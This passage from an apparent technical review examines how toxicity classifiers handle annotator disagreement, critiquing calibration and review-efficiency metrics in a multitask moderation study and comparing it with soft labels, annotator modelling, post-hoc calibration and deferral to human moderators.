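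Average scores also don't show how much individual decisions depend on the random seed. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity classifiers that differed only in their seeds and had similar average accuracy. The decision could change with the seed for about 30% of the texts, and the classifiers sometimes gave different labels to texts on which annotators were unanimous. Retraining the multitask model with a different seed might therefore noticeably change which comments are sent to moderators, even if its F1 stayed the same.

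### What the calibration figures measure

The calibration results are mixed. With cross-entropy or squared error as the disagreement loss, ECE worsens from 0.096 to 0.12, while the other two measures improve slightly. With 20 bins, ECE improves to 0.073 and the other two worsen.

Adaptive calibration error resembles ECE but puts the same number of predictions in each bin, so no bin depends on a handful of comments. Log loss is the average cross-entropy on the test comments. Villate-Castillo and colleagues call the ECE results surprising, cite a finding by Nixon and colleagues that ECE is unreliable, and conclude that the auxiliary task improves calibration.

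The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Log loss, like the Brier score, also improves when a model gets better at separating toxic comments from the rest, and the F1 scores suggest that the multitask models did. Slightly better separation and worse calibration could together produce the same figures. The adaptive errors are hard to interpret because they are about a thousand times smaller than the ECEs, although both should be average gaps between probabilities and outcomes. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin, but hardly by that much, so the software probably scaled the two measures differently. The adaptive error changes by less than 4% in every version.

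The log losses also suggest that all four models' probabilities are poorly calibrated. Giving every comment a 38.5% probability of being toxic would produce a log loss of about 0.667, assuming the test comments have the same toxic share as the whole selection. The trained models score only a little better, between 0.633 and 0.657, even though they classify comments far more accurately than a constant prediction could. Focal loss and class weights may be part of the reason, since both shift the probabilities. Post-hoc calibration might remove much of the problem and could change which model looks best.

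All three measures are also limited because they compare the model's probabilities with the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this comparison is ill defined for tasks on which people inherently disagree. Suppose annotators split 7 to 3 in favour of "toxic" on each of ten comments. A model that predicts this split exactly gives each comment a 0.7 probability of being toxic. It matches the majority label every time, but its confidence is only 0.7, so its ECE is 0.3. To reach an ECE of zero, it would have to give every comment a probability of 1, which misrepresents what the annotators thought.

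Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes on each item. Its creators had chosen items on which earlier annotators were divided. RoBERTa, a language model, had an accuracy of 0.74 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14. An "oracle" that repeated the annotators' vote shares had perfect accuracy but an ECE of 0.25, so by this measure it was worse calibrated than RoBERTa.

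They propose comparing the model with the votes on each item instead, in three ways:

- The distribution error is the distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. With two labels, it is the difference between the predicted probability of "toxic" and the vote share.
- The entropy error compares how undecided the model is with how divided the annotators are.
- The ranking score is the share of items for which the model puts the labels in the same order of popularity as the annotators do. For a yes-or-no toxicity label, this is the same as accuracy against the majority, ties aside.

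The oracle scores perfectly on all three measures. The measures need enough votes on each item to estimate opinion, and Baan and colleagues acknowledge that most datasets have too few.

In the toxicity experiments, a higher ECE could therefore reflect better or worse probabilities. Learning to predict disagreement might have made the toxicity output less certain about divided comments, which would bring it closer to the votes but raise its ECE. If an average of 20% of annotators dissented from the majority, a model that predicted every vote share perfectly would have an ECE of 0.20, higher than any of the four models tested. The small improvements in log loss do not show a closer match to the votes either.

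With at least ten votes per comment, the researchers could have measured how far the toxicity probability was from the vote share. The closest evidence they report is the error in the predicted disagreement score, which falls in every version. But that score comes from the other output, so a smaller error does not guarantee that the toxicity probability is closer to the vote share.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) adapted ECE to this purpose in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They replaced the majority label with labels drawn in proportion to the votes, as Stutz and colleagues did for conformal prediction, and averaged the result over 100 draws. A prediction of 0.7 is then well calibrated for a comment with a 7 to 3 vote. In an artificial dataset where one group of examples had a 70% majority, they adjusted a model's probabilities to fit the majority labels. Ordinary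 ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while the vote-based version rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. A model's ordinary ECE can therefore improve while its probabilities move further from the votes.

A platform with a clear policy may want a model to estimate the probability that a comment breaks a rule, rather than match the annotators' votes. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) considers tasks with a true answer that annotators report imperfectly, and warns that adjusting a model towards their level of agreement can worsen its calibration to the truth. The vote share seems a more sensible target for Civil Comments, because its annotators gave their own judgement.

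### Model errors among the comments sent for review

Better calibration would not necessarily save moderators work. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that calibration measures such as the Brier score do not correlate well with how a model performs alongside a moderator. One reason is that the system uses uncertainty to rank comments for review. Halving every score's distance from 0.5, for example, would change the calibration but not the ranking.

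They proposed a measure called review efficiency, which is the share of the comments sent to a moderator that the model would otherwise have classified wrongly. Villate-Castillo and colleagues rename it Model Uncertainty-aware Review Efficiency (MURE). In their experiments it covers the comments that keep both labels in their conformal set:

MURE = uncertain comments that the model gets wrong / all uncertain comments

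| Model | MURE, LAC | MURE, class-conditional LAC | F1 on the comments kept, LAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task classifier | 0.408 | 0.353 | 0.805 |
| Multitask, cross-entropy | 0.408 | 0.353 | 0.807 |
| Multitask, squared error | 0.411 | 0.364 | 0.812 |
| Multitask, 20 bins | 0.420 | 0.365 | 0.809 |

Under LAC, the main method for label sets, the single-task classifier has misclassified about 41 of every 100 comments it sends for review. The best multitask version raises that to 42. With the cross-entropy loss, the gain is less than one error per 1,000 comments sent. Conformal risk control gives nearly the same results as LAC, as expected.

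The reported figures imply that this method sends about 30% of comments to a moderator. A classifier with an F1 of about 72 gets roughly 22% of these comments wrong if it makes the two kinds of mistake about equally often. The label sets miss the correct answer for 10% of comments, which leaves errors on another 12% that do go to a moderator. Those errors make up 41% of the comments sent, so about 29% of all comments are sent. Choosing the same number of comments at random would give a MURE of about 22% rather than 41%. The auxiliary task adds about one percentage point at best, so most of the benefit comes from using the classifier's uncertainty at all.

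Kivlichan and colleagues show how review efficiency affects the accuracy of the whole system, assuming that the moderator is always right:

system accuracy = model accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

With 30% of comments reviewed, raising review efficiency from 0.408 to 0.420 adds 0.36 percentage points. In a batch of 10,000 comments, the moderator would read 3,000 and correct about 36 more errors. Real moderators make mistakes, though. Also, an "error" in these experiments only means a mismatch with the majority label. When the annotators split 6 to 4, a moderator might reasonably choose the model's label over the majority's.

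The formula requires both models to send the same share of comments for review. Villate-Castillo and colleagues let each model's label sets determine how many comments to send, so a model could also raise its MURE by sending fewer, more doubtful comments. Comparing the models with the same number of comments reviewed would avoid this.

### Ambiguous comments and the review load

MURE does not account for comments that the system flags for predicted disagreement. Villate-Castillo and colleagues therefore introduced Comment Ambiguity-aware Review Efficiency (CARE), the share of truly ambiguous comments that the system flags as ambiguous. A comment is truly ambiguous if its actual disagreement score is at least γ.

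CARE = ambiguous comments flagged / all ambiguous comments

They combine the two measures in the Review F1 score (R-F1):

R-F1 = 2 × MURE × CARE / (MURE + CARE)

F1 usually combines precision and recall for a single task. R-F1 mixes two tasks, because its precision concerns the model's errors and its recall concerns disagreement among annotators.

Flagging more comments never lowers CARE, so the researchers held CARE constant to compare models. They adjusted the threshold until the system caught 85% of ambiguous comments, or 95% in the 20-bin version. Any gain in R-F1 therefore comes entirely from MURE. For example, the squared-error version has an R-F1 of 0.553 and the pair of single-task models has 0.551, because their MURE differs only slightly.

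The 20-bin version has the highest R-F1, at 0.582, but most of its lead comes from the higher setting for CARE. With CARE at 0.95, the squared-error version would score about 0.573. If it flagged every comment as ambiguous, its CARE would be 1 and its R-F1 would also reach 0.582. A higher R-F1 can therefore mean more work for moderators.

The false positive rate, the share of unambiguous comments that the system flags as ambiguous, is a better indicator of the workload. With squared error and the basic intervals, the multitask model catches 85% of ambiguous comments but also flags 56.2% of unambiguous ones, compared with 56.4% for the separate models. The table applies these rates to 100 comments, assuming 40 are ambiguous.

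| Method | Ambiguous comments flagged, of 40 | Other comments flagged, of 60 | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask model, squared error | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| Two separate models, squared error | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| Random choice of 68 comments | 27 | 41 | 68 |
| Single-task classifier's own uncertainty | 17 | 14 | 31 |

The moderator would have to read about two thirds of the comments to see 34 of the 40 ambiguous ones, while a random selection of the same size would contain 27. Any comments sent to the moderator solely because both labels remain would add to the number to read. If only ten of the 100 comments were ambiguous, the system would still flag about 59, and only one in seven of those would be ambiguous.

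The last row comes from a separate test that used only the classifier's uncertainty to identify ambiguous comments. This method caught 43% of ambiguous comments and flagged 24% of the others. (The researchers list the 43% under MURE, but it matches CARE, because they write that the classifier catches at most about 45%, and the accompanying R-F1 fits only that reading.) A classifier that has never seen the annotators' split can therefore find some of the contested comments. The disagreement output makes it possible to catch more than 45% by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

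With the basic intervals, the multitask model raises only one fewer false alarm per 500 unambiguous comments than two separate models do. With the cross-entropy loss, its false positive rate varies from 0.555 to 0.562 depending on the method used for label sets, even though that method plays no part in flagging ambiguous comments. Differences of a few thousandths are therefore too small to interpret.

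With the gamma score, the gap in false positive rates is larger, at 57.3% for the multitask model and 59.6% for the separate ones, but the increase cannot come from better predictions of disagreement. The gamma score leaves the order of the comments unchanged, so if both interval methods catch 85% of ambiguous comments, they should flag the same comments and have the same false positive rate. The gap may be larger because many of the gamma intervals reach the top of the scale, where a threshold can no longer distinguish between comments.

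In the 20-bin version, the result depends heavily on the interval method. With the basic intervals, the multitask model is worse than the separate models, flagging 80.1% of unambiguous comments compared with their 76.2%. With the method designed for bins, it appears far better, flagging 42.7% compared with their 79.4%. This is the largest gain in the study. If 40 of 100 comments were ambiguous, the multitask model would flag 64 of the 100, and the separate models would flag 86.

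There are two reasons to distrust that gain. The intervals should contain the actual disagreement score 90% of the time, but they contained it only 79% of the time for the multitask model and 80% for the single-task one. With tens of thousands of calibration comments, chance would move coverage by well under one percentage point, so something probably went wrong in applying the method. The correlation between being flagged and actual disagreement was also lower for the multitask model (0.196) than for the separate models (0.344). This is hard to reconcile with the gain, because the flags of a system that caught as many ambiguous comments with about half the false alarms should correlate more strongly with disagreement.

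Villate-Castillo and colleagues conclude that the multitask model generally outperforms the separate models, but acknowledge that some of the improvements are small and that the single-task classifier's uncertainty is already reasonably aligned with ambiguity. They also emphasise that one network needs less computation than two. This advantage is the most secure because it follows from the design and requires only that the shared network perform about as well as the separate ones. The experiments give little reason to think it performs worse with the cross-entropy or squared-error loss.

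They also acknowledge that they did not test the framework on the usual mix of comments a platform receives, in which toxic comments are much rarer. Few datasets have enough votes per comment to train it, and few include the earlier messages that annotators would need to judge a reply. Annotators seldom disagree much in collections such as Wiki Detox, a set of comments from Wikipedia discussions, which leaves the model little disagreement to learn from. The researchers expect it to work there as a conventional toxicity classifier, and they hope to test it with companies on real moderation work.

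## Other ways to learn from the votes, and how they compare

Villate-Castillo and colleagues compared their multitask model only with single-task versions of it. Researchers have also trained models directly on soft labels, trained them to predict how each annotator would vote, or trained them on the usual majority labels and adjusted their probabilities afterwards. Which of these methods a developer can use depends on what the dataset records.

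| Method | What the model predicts | What the data must record |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | The vote share | Vote counts for each comment |
| Auxiliary task | The majority label and the disagreement score | Vote counts for each comment |
| One output per annotator | Each annotator's vote | Who cast each vote, with many votes from each person |
| Annotator embeddings | Each annotator's vote | Who cast each vote |
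| Demographic groups | How members of a group would vote | Each annotator's group, and the group the comment is about |
| Post-hoc calibration | Adjusted probabilities | At least one vote per comment in a held-out set |

### Predicting each annotator's vote

In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran studied models with a shared encoder and one output per annotator. Training on a comment updates only the encoder and the outputs for the annotators who labelled it. If the outputs for three annotators are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the predicted vote is 2 to 1, and the spread between the outputs measures disagreement. Xu and Jurgens write that the uncertainty of these models is in line with how much annotators disagree.

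Each output needs plenty of examples from its annotator. A model of this kind for Civil Comments would need 8,899 outputs, each trained only on the comments one person labelled. In the HateXplain study, only 106 annotators had labelled enough training posts to get an output. An alternative is to group annotators who tend to agree and model each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this predicted labels better than majority-vote training or separate models for individuals, and used fewer resources than the separate models.

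Another solution is to give each annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training and combines with the text. People who vote alike end up with similar numbers, so the model can predict reasonably well how someone will vote even if they have labelled only a few comments. According to Xu and Jurgens, this makes it possible to model thousands of annotators.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used embeddings to let a developer choose whose views a classifier follows. The developer might ask for a jury of six men and six women, split evenly among four racial groups. For each new comment, the software draws annotators who fit those seats, predicts how each would rate the comment and combines the predictions. It repeats the draw several times because different people could fill the same seats. The developer might learn that 58% of the jury would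 call the comment toxic, and can see which jurors would disagree.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the annotators of a large toxicity dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. These juries changed the classification of 14% of the comments. The choice of jury therefore matters in practice, although the study does not show that the new classifications were better.

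Jury learning had an average error of 0.62 in predicting a juror's rating, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. Some of that gap is inevitable, because a classifier that gives one answer per comment cannot match everyone's rating when people disagree. But jury learning also predicted the annotators' combined rating better, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. Modelling individuals can therefore help even when a platform needs only one answer.

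Many datasets don't identify individual annotators but do record their demographic group. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, built a model that needs only the annotator's group and the group that a post targets. It has one output for each annotator group and one for each target group, and adds the two relevant outputs. With four groups of each kind, that makes eight outputs, whereas a separate output for every pairing would make 16, some with very little data. With twenty of each, it makes 40 instead of 400.

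They tested how well the model predicted the judgements of annotators from the targeted group, such as Black annotators' judgements of posts about Black people. On a hate speech dataset, the new model's F1 averaged 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a model that received the annotator's group as extra words in the text and 0.49 for one that received only the group the post targeted. Recall, the share of toxic posts that a model catches, also varied less between groups, with a gap of 0.17 between the best and worst groups, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 for the other models. When software predicted the target group, the new model's F1 fell to 0.59 but was still higher than the other models'.

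This is consistent with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographics add little to a model that already has data on how each annotator votes, because Gupta and colleagues' model has no data on individual annotators. Gupta and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on soft labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain a simpler method would have achieved. Their model still missed 47% of the posts about Asian people that Asian annotators considered toxic.

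### The 2025 shared task

A competition with common datasets and scoring rules gives a broader comparison. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning With Disagreements shared task, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams could predict the distribution of votes, each annotator's vote, or both. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. None covered toxicity, though the 2023 edition included hate speech and offensive language.

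The three teams that best predicted the distribution all began by predicting individual votes. The top two gave large language models examples of each annotator's earlier answers. The winning team found that these examples improved its results greatly, while demographic information had a negligible effect. Another team, which used a smaller model, benefited from demographic information, especially nationality and ethnicity.

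Irony is the closest of the four tasks to toxicity moderation, because annotators gave yes-or-no answers about short posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit. The winning system's predictions differed from the vote share by an average of 21 percentage points. A baseline that gave every post the same distribution was off by 26 points. With about five votes per post, some error was unavoidable. A system that trained directly on the vote distribution, without information about annotators, was also off by 21 points and tied for first place. Knowing who the annotators are may therefore do little to improve predictions of how many will say yes.

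Predicting individual votes on irony was even harder. The winning team mispredicted 28.9% of votes, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the more common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline.

One team used a design related to the auxiliary task, with one output for the soft label and another for a particular annotator's vote. It ranked below the baseline overall on both of the competition's tasks. This result is weak evidence about auxiliary tasks in general, because the teams also used different language models and training data. The competition also tested only annotators whose votes were in the training data, whereas a platform would usually want to predict how new people will react.

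### Training directly on soft labels

In a controlled comparison, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, trained RoBERTa on 41,832 posts labelled for hate speech, once with majority labels and once with soft labels, using five random seeds for each. The soft-label models matched the votes slightly better and were slightly better calibrated in the ordinary sense, with about the same F1.

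The soft-label models were still often highly confident about posts that divided annotators. Khurana and colleagues suggest that three to five votes per post may be too few to learn from. The softmax formula they used to calculate soft labels may also have contributed, because it overstates the majority's share of a split vote. It turns a 3 to 2 vote into a training target of 0.73 instead of 0.6, and a 4 to 1 vote into 0.95 instead of 0.8.

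Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, compared majority labels, soft labels and one output per annotator on 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments. Three native speakers of each comment's dialect (Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan) judged whether it was sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. The table shows results averaged over two Arabic language models and the three dialects.

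| Training method | F1 | Average distance from the vote share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.751 to 0.755 for all three methods | 25.4 |
| Soft labels | | 24.3 |
| One output per annotator | | 23.5 |

The improvements were small, and the difference from majority-label training was statistically clear in only 5 of 16 comparisons. Soft labels usually brought predictions closer to the votes on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones, as would happen if a model became less certain about everything. A lower average distance therefore does not mean that the model has learned which comments divide people.

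### Adjusting a finished model

If soft labels help mainly by making a model less certain, a developer might get most of the benefit by adjusting the probabilities after training. Bisharat and colleagues tested this with the 9,553 Instagram comments described earlier, which a majority of five workers had judged to be cyberbullying. Workers could grade a comment as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying, or as not cyberbullying. The researchers set aside the "not cyberbullying" votes and had models predict how the rest were divided among the three levels, using the comment and the five before it in the thread.

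The main comparison is between two models that differ only in whether they learned from the majority label or from the votes. Each predicts whether a comment is worse than mild, and then whether it is severe. If three workers choose "moderate" and two choose "severe", the majority-trained model's targets are 1 and 0, and the vote-trained model's are 1 and 0.4.

Bisharat and colleagues measured how far each prediction was from the votes by adding up the squared differences for the three levels. For that 3 to 2 comment, a prediction of 100% "moderate" scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and a prediction of 80% "moderate" and 20% "severe" scores 0.08. This is a form of the Brier score that uses the votes instead of the majority label.

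Even a perfect model could not reach zero, because five votes are only a sample of what people think. If q is the true share of annotators who would choose a level and n is the number of votes, a model that knew every share exactly would score this on average:

lowest expected score = (1 − sum of q² over the levels) / n

For a true split of 60% to 40% and five votes, that is (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) / 5 = 0.096. Bisharat and colleagues estimated an average of 0.069 for the whole collection and called it the sampling-noise floor. They calculated it from the observed votes, which understate disagreement in small panels, so the real floor is probably closer to 0.086.

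The table shows how much of the gap between the unadjusted majority-trained model and the estimated floor each step closed.

| Model | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, no adjustment | 0.294 | 0% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a 12-parameter map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| With a 12-parameter map fitted to the votes | 0.144 | 67% |
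| Trained on the votes, with the map fitted to the votes | 0.137 | 70% |

Temperature scaling is the simplest post-hoc calibration method. A model produces a score for each level and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number before the conversion. For example, dividing by 2 changes probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The developer chooses the number that makes the probabilities best fit labelled comments. Here, choosing it required only majority labels, yet the scaling closed half the gap because the original model was badly overconfident.

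The 12-parameter map can also move probability between particular levels. It takes the logarithms of the three probabilities, combines them using nine weights and adds three constants. This lets it learn how people tend to disagree. When the majority called a comment mild, 96% of dissenting votes were for "moderate", and when the majority called it severe, 27% were for "mild".

Retraining on the votes added very little. The vote-trained model scored 0.155 without any adjustment, slightly worse than the majority-trained model with the map, and was better than that model by 0.007 when it used the map too. Models trained on artificially softened majority labels reached 0.143 with the same map, so the votes themselves seem to account for most of that gain. When Bisharat and colleagues hid one vote per comment and tested how well the models predicted it, the vote-trained model was still slightly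 better in all ten splits of the data. It had no clear advantage on the 487 severe comments, the ones a moderator would most need to catch.

A higher floor would not change this order. With a floor of 0.086, temperature scaling would close about 54% of the gap and the full procedure about 76%.

Post-hoc calibration also needs few votes. Fitting the map to one vote per comment gave a score of 0.146, practically the same as fitting it to all five. The map has only 12 parameters, so it can learn the general pattern of disagreement from many comments with one vote each. A platform would still need several votes per comment to check how well the model predicts disagreement about individual comments.

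The models were much harder to tell apart by F1. The best five of the 11 systems in that comparison scored between 0.68 and 0.70. The vote-trained model scored highest, at 0.696, compared with 0.685 for its majority-trained counterpart. When the researchers retrained both with five seeds and applied the map, the vote-trained model was ahead every time, by an average of 1.7 points. Training on votes can therefore raise F1 slightly without an auxiliary task, which may explain some of the small gain that Villate-Castillo and colleagues reported.

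### Irony, abuse and differences between groups

Bisharat and colleagues repeated the test on EPIC, a dataset of yes-or-no judgements about irony, and ConvAbuse, a dataset of conversations rated for abuse on five levels. The figures are the percentage of the gap closed after each step.

| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Map fitted to the votes | Training on the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram severity | 50 | 67 | 70 |
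| EPIC, irony | 63 | 63 | 67 |
| ConvAbuse, abuse severity | 27 | 22 | 32 |

Temperature scaling gave the largest improvement on all three datasets, and training on the votes added three to five points to the best result without it. The map helped only on the Instagram comments. On ConvAbuse it did worse than temperature scaling, possibly because five levels require 30 parameters instead of 12, which makes the map easier to overfit. No method closed a third of the gap on ConvAbuse, so calibration should not be expected to recover most of the annotators' distribution on every task.

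EPIC also records annotators' gender. Men called 32.3% of the posts ironic and women 30.4%, but men's majority answer differed from women's on 26% of posts. Some of those differences would occur by chance if only a few men and a few women judged each post.

| Model | Distance from men's votes | Distance from women's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| With calibration | 0.212 | 0.249 |
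| Trained on the votes | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Both groups benefited, but the gap between them was 0.037 after calibration and 0.038 after training on the votes, and the difference between these figures was not statistically significant. A model that predicts one distribution for each post cannot represent a difference between how men and women would vote on it. A group with fewer votes or more internal disagreement is also harder to predict, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the model neglects women's views. Urbinati and colleagues found a related problem in some moderation models, which predicted minority annotators' labels accurately but with low confidence.

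To represent the two groups separately, a developer would need a method such as jury learning and have to decide how much weight to give each group. Soft labels avoid that decision by giving every recorded vote equal weight, so whoever recruited the annotators has already influenced the result.

### How well a model can predict disagreement

An auxiliary task can only help moderators find contested comments if something in the text indicates that people will disagree. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tested this on three datasets of graded ratings in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*. They measured disagreement as the variance of the ratings and compared two ways of predicting it. One model predicted the variance directly, much like the multitask model's disagreement output. Others predicted the full distribution of ratings, from which the researchers calculated the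 variance.

| Dataset | Annotators per comment | Rank correlation, direct prediction | Rank correlation, best distribution model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | About 4 | 0.389 | 0.393 |
| Hate speech | About 11 | 0.424 | 0.454 |
| Toxicity | About 5 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

The two approaches ranked comments about equally well. Direct prediction usually had a lower squared error, but the ranking matters more for deciding which comments a moderator should see first. For this purpose, a model trained on soft labels may not need a separate disagreement output. The toxicity ratings come from Kumar and colleagues, whose participants often disagreed. A model trained only on a yes-or-no version of the ratings reached 0.290.

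The correlations would probably be higher with more votes per comment, since random variation in a small panel makes disagreement harder to predict. The hate speech dataset fits this explanation, although it also differs from the others in content. Zhang and Çöltekin also used the F1 for detecting any disagreement, which is less informative. It was about 0.92 on the toxicity data, but around 85% of those comments had some disagreement, so labelling every comment as disputed would give practically the same score.

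The models did worst on comments that split people into opposing camps. Zhang and Çöltekin scored this split from 0, when nobody holds opposing views, to 1, when half the annotators choose the low end of the scale and half the high end. For comments with a true score near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. Such comments were rare in the training data, and the text may not contain enough information about what separates the two camps.

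In the Arabic sexism study, Bazaid and Zubiaga reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They measured how often a model ranked a contested comment above a unanimous one, which random guessing would do half the time. Their trained language models did so 58% to 67% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for a much simpler model that only counted words. Soft labels usually improved on majority labels, but by at most four percentage points.

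Random annotator mistakes are unlikely to be the main reason. When annotators saw 96 of the comments again in later sessions, they repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time on average. Two annotators of the same comment disagreed about 23% of the time, so most of the disagreement seems to come from stable differences between people. This is some of the best evidence on self-consistency in a task close to toxicity, although 96 comments is a small sample and the annotators had passed several rounds of screening. The models may have failed because the text did not show where these people's standards differed, or because about 1,500 training comments per dialect were too few.

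### Whether language models can stand in for annotators

A large language model could in principle predict disagreement without training on votes. Bazaid and Zubiaga told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra that three Arabic speakers had judged a comment, and asked how many had called it sexist. On the combined test set, its estimates differed from the vote share by an average of 20 percentage points, less than those of any model they had trained. Its F1 of 0.81 was also the highest. But it ranked a contested comment above a unanimous one only 60% of the time, no better than counting words. It can therefore estimate votes well on average but not reliably identify which comments need a second opinion.

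It also made different mistakes from the trained models. When asked the simpler question of whether a comment was sexist, it often flagged religious advice about modesty, such as a comment telling women that wearing the hijab is an obligation. The annotators usually did not consider such comments sexist. The trained models more often missed implicit sexism. Replacing annotators with this model would therefore change a platform's standard for what counts as sexist, as well as lower its costs.

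Asking a language model to play people with different backgrounds does not solve this. Xu and Jurgens report that the results depend heavily on the prompt and can amplify stereotypes, and that the described traits explain only a small part of the variation between real annotators. Having the model reason before it answers has produced mixed results. In one study they cite, long reasoning helped the model settle on a final answer more than it helped match the model's probabilities to the spread of human votes.

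Calibration can correct some of the overconfidence. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, graded the Instagram comments with an average confidence of 0.96. The 12-parameter map reduced its distance from the votes to 0.160. For Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, the map reduced the distance from 0.342 to 0.149, close to the 0.144 of the majority-trained model with the same map. The map still required real votes from annotators.

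### Choosing which comments to send to a person

Khurana and colleagues proposed using predicted votes to decide when a model should abstain. Their method, Crowd-Calibrator, compares an ordinary classifier's probabilities with an estimate of how people would vote. If the classifier gives a post a 0.95 probability of being hateful but the estimated vote share is 0.55, the system abstains because the two differ so much. If both figures are 0.55, they match, so the system does not abstain, even though the post is contested. The researchers therefore also tried a version that accounts for the classifier's own uncertainty.

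Crowd-Calibrator estimates the votes on hate speech using a small model for each annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 posts. For a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it uses examples from ChaosNLI, which have 100 votes each. It performed better than existing abstention methods on the second task, but only about as well on hate speech. The much larger number of votes per example in ChaosNLI may explain the difference, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

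Bisharat and colleagues tested whether knowing exactly how much the annotators disagreed would help decide which comments to send to a person. They ranked the Instagram comments in three ways and sent the top part of each ranking to a person. The first ranking put the comments with the lowest model confidence first. The second put those with the most disagreement among the actual votes first, as if the system had a perfect disagreement predictor. The third combined the two. The table shows how often the model matched the majority label on the remaining comments.

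| Ranking | Accuracy with 30% sent to people | Accuracy with 50% sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | 0.770 | 0.797 |
| Actual disagreement | 0.750 | not reported |
| Both combined | 0.772 | 0.828 |

With 30% of comments sent to people, adding perfect knowledge of the votes to the model's confidence improved accuracy by 0.002, or about 13 more correct answers among nearly 6,700 comments. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.005 to 0.009, so the true effect could be zero, but a large benefit is unlikely. The result was the same with fewer comments sent to people.

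The combined ranking looks clearly better at 50%, but the test is biased towards it. The most contested comments are also those whose majority label is most likely to change with a different panel, so removing them leaves an easier test set even if the model is no better at recognising its mistakes. The combined ranking has the same advantage at 30%, which makes its lack of a gain there more convincing.

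Disagreement was still related to errors, as the model made mistakes 1.9 times as often on contested comments (those on which no level received at least four votes) as on clear ones. But contested comments made up about three quarters of the collection, so a person with time to read only 30% could not cover them all. The model's uncertainty also hardly helped to identify them. It was higher for a contested comment than for a clear one 54% of the time, and calibration barely changed this.

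### What this means for the auxiliary task

None of these experiments tested a model like the one by Villate-Castillo and colleagues. The nearest equivalents suggest that such a model should have to beat both a single-task classifier with post-hoc calibration and one trained on soft labels. Villate-Castillo and colleagues tested neither, although their classifiers' log losses were poor enough for calibration to improve them considerably.

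Post-hoc calibration, however, would not necessarily change a moderator's work. With two labels, temperature scaling keeps the comments in the same order of confidence, so a moderator who reviews a fixed number of comments would see the same ones. The label sets in the conformal review rule would not change either, because the cut-off would move with the probabilities. An auxiliary task can change both the comments a moderator sees and the label sets, since it changes what the encoder learns and adds another way to rank comments.

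The deferral test casts doubt on whether this extra ranking would catch many more errors. Even the actual votes added almost nothing at 30%, and a model's predictions of them would be less accurate. But the Instagram comments had all already been judged cyberbullying, and annotators disagreed about how severe they were. Nearly all had at least one dissenting vote. On a news site, most comments are plainly harmless, and the important disagreements are about whether a comment is toxic at all. Disagreement could be easier to predict there and more useful for finding errors, but it might also overlap more with the classifier's own uncertainty.

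The test also counted a review as useful only if it prevented a mismatch with the majority label. Some platforms may want a person to look at a comment that divides readers 6 to 4 even when the model's label matches the majority. For them, the relevant measure is how many contested comments the system finds for a given review load. Bisharat and colleagues found that a model's general uncertainty could not identify these comments, but they did not train an output specifically to do so. On the toxicity data, the disagreement output found more contested comments than the classifier's uncertainty alone, but it also produced many more false alarms. A fair test would compare that output with the disagreement implied by a soft-label model, with both sending the same number of comments to moderators.

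## Simulations of review with limited moderator time

Moderators can read only a limited number of comments in a day. Several research groups have therefore fixed the number of reviews in advance and compared ways of choosing which comments to review. Most of these studies are simulations in which a program replaces the human moderator and looks up the correct label for each chosen comment.

### Ranking by toxicity or by uncertainty

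Kivlichan and colleagues, who proposed the review efficiency measure, set up an early version of this test in 2021. A classifier scores every comment, a ranking determines which ones go to the reviewer, and the rest keep the classifier's label. The reviewer is an "oracle" who always gives the dataset's own label.

Oracle-model collaborative accuracy is the share of all comments that have the right label after review. Suppose a classifier labels 9,600 of 10,000 comments correctly, and a reviewer reads 200 comments and corrects the 80 that the classifier got wrong. Combined accuracy rises from 96% to 96.8%. Review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the classifier got wrong, is 80/200, or 40%. Review effectiveness, the share of all the classifier's mistakes that the reviewer catches, is 80/400, or 20%.

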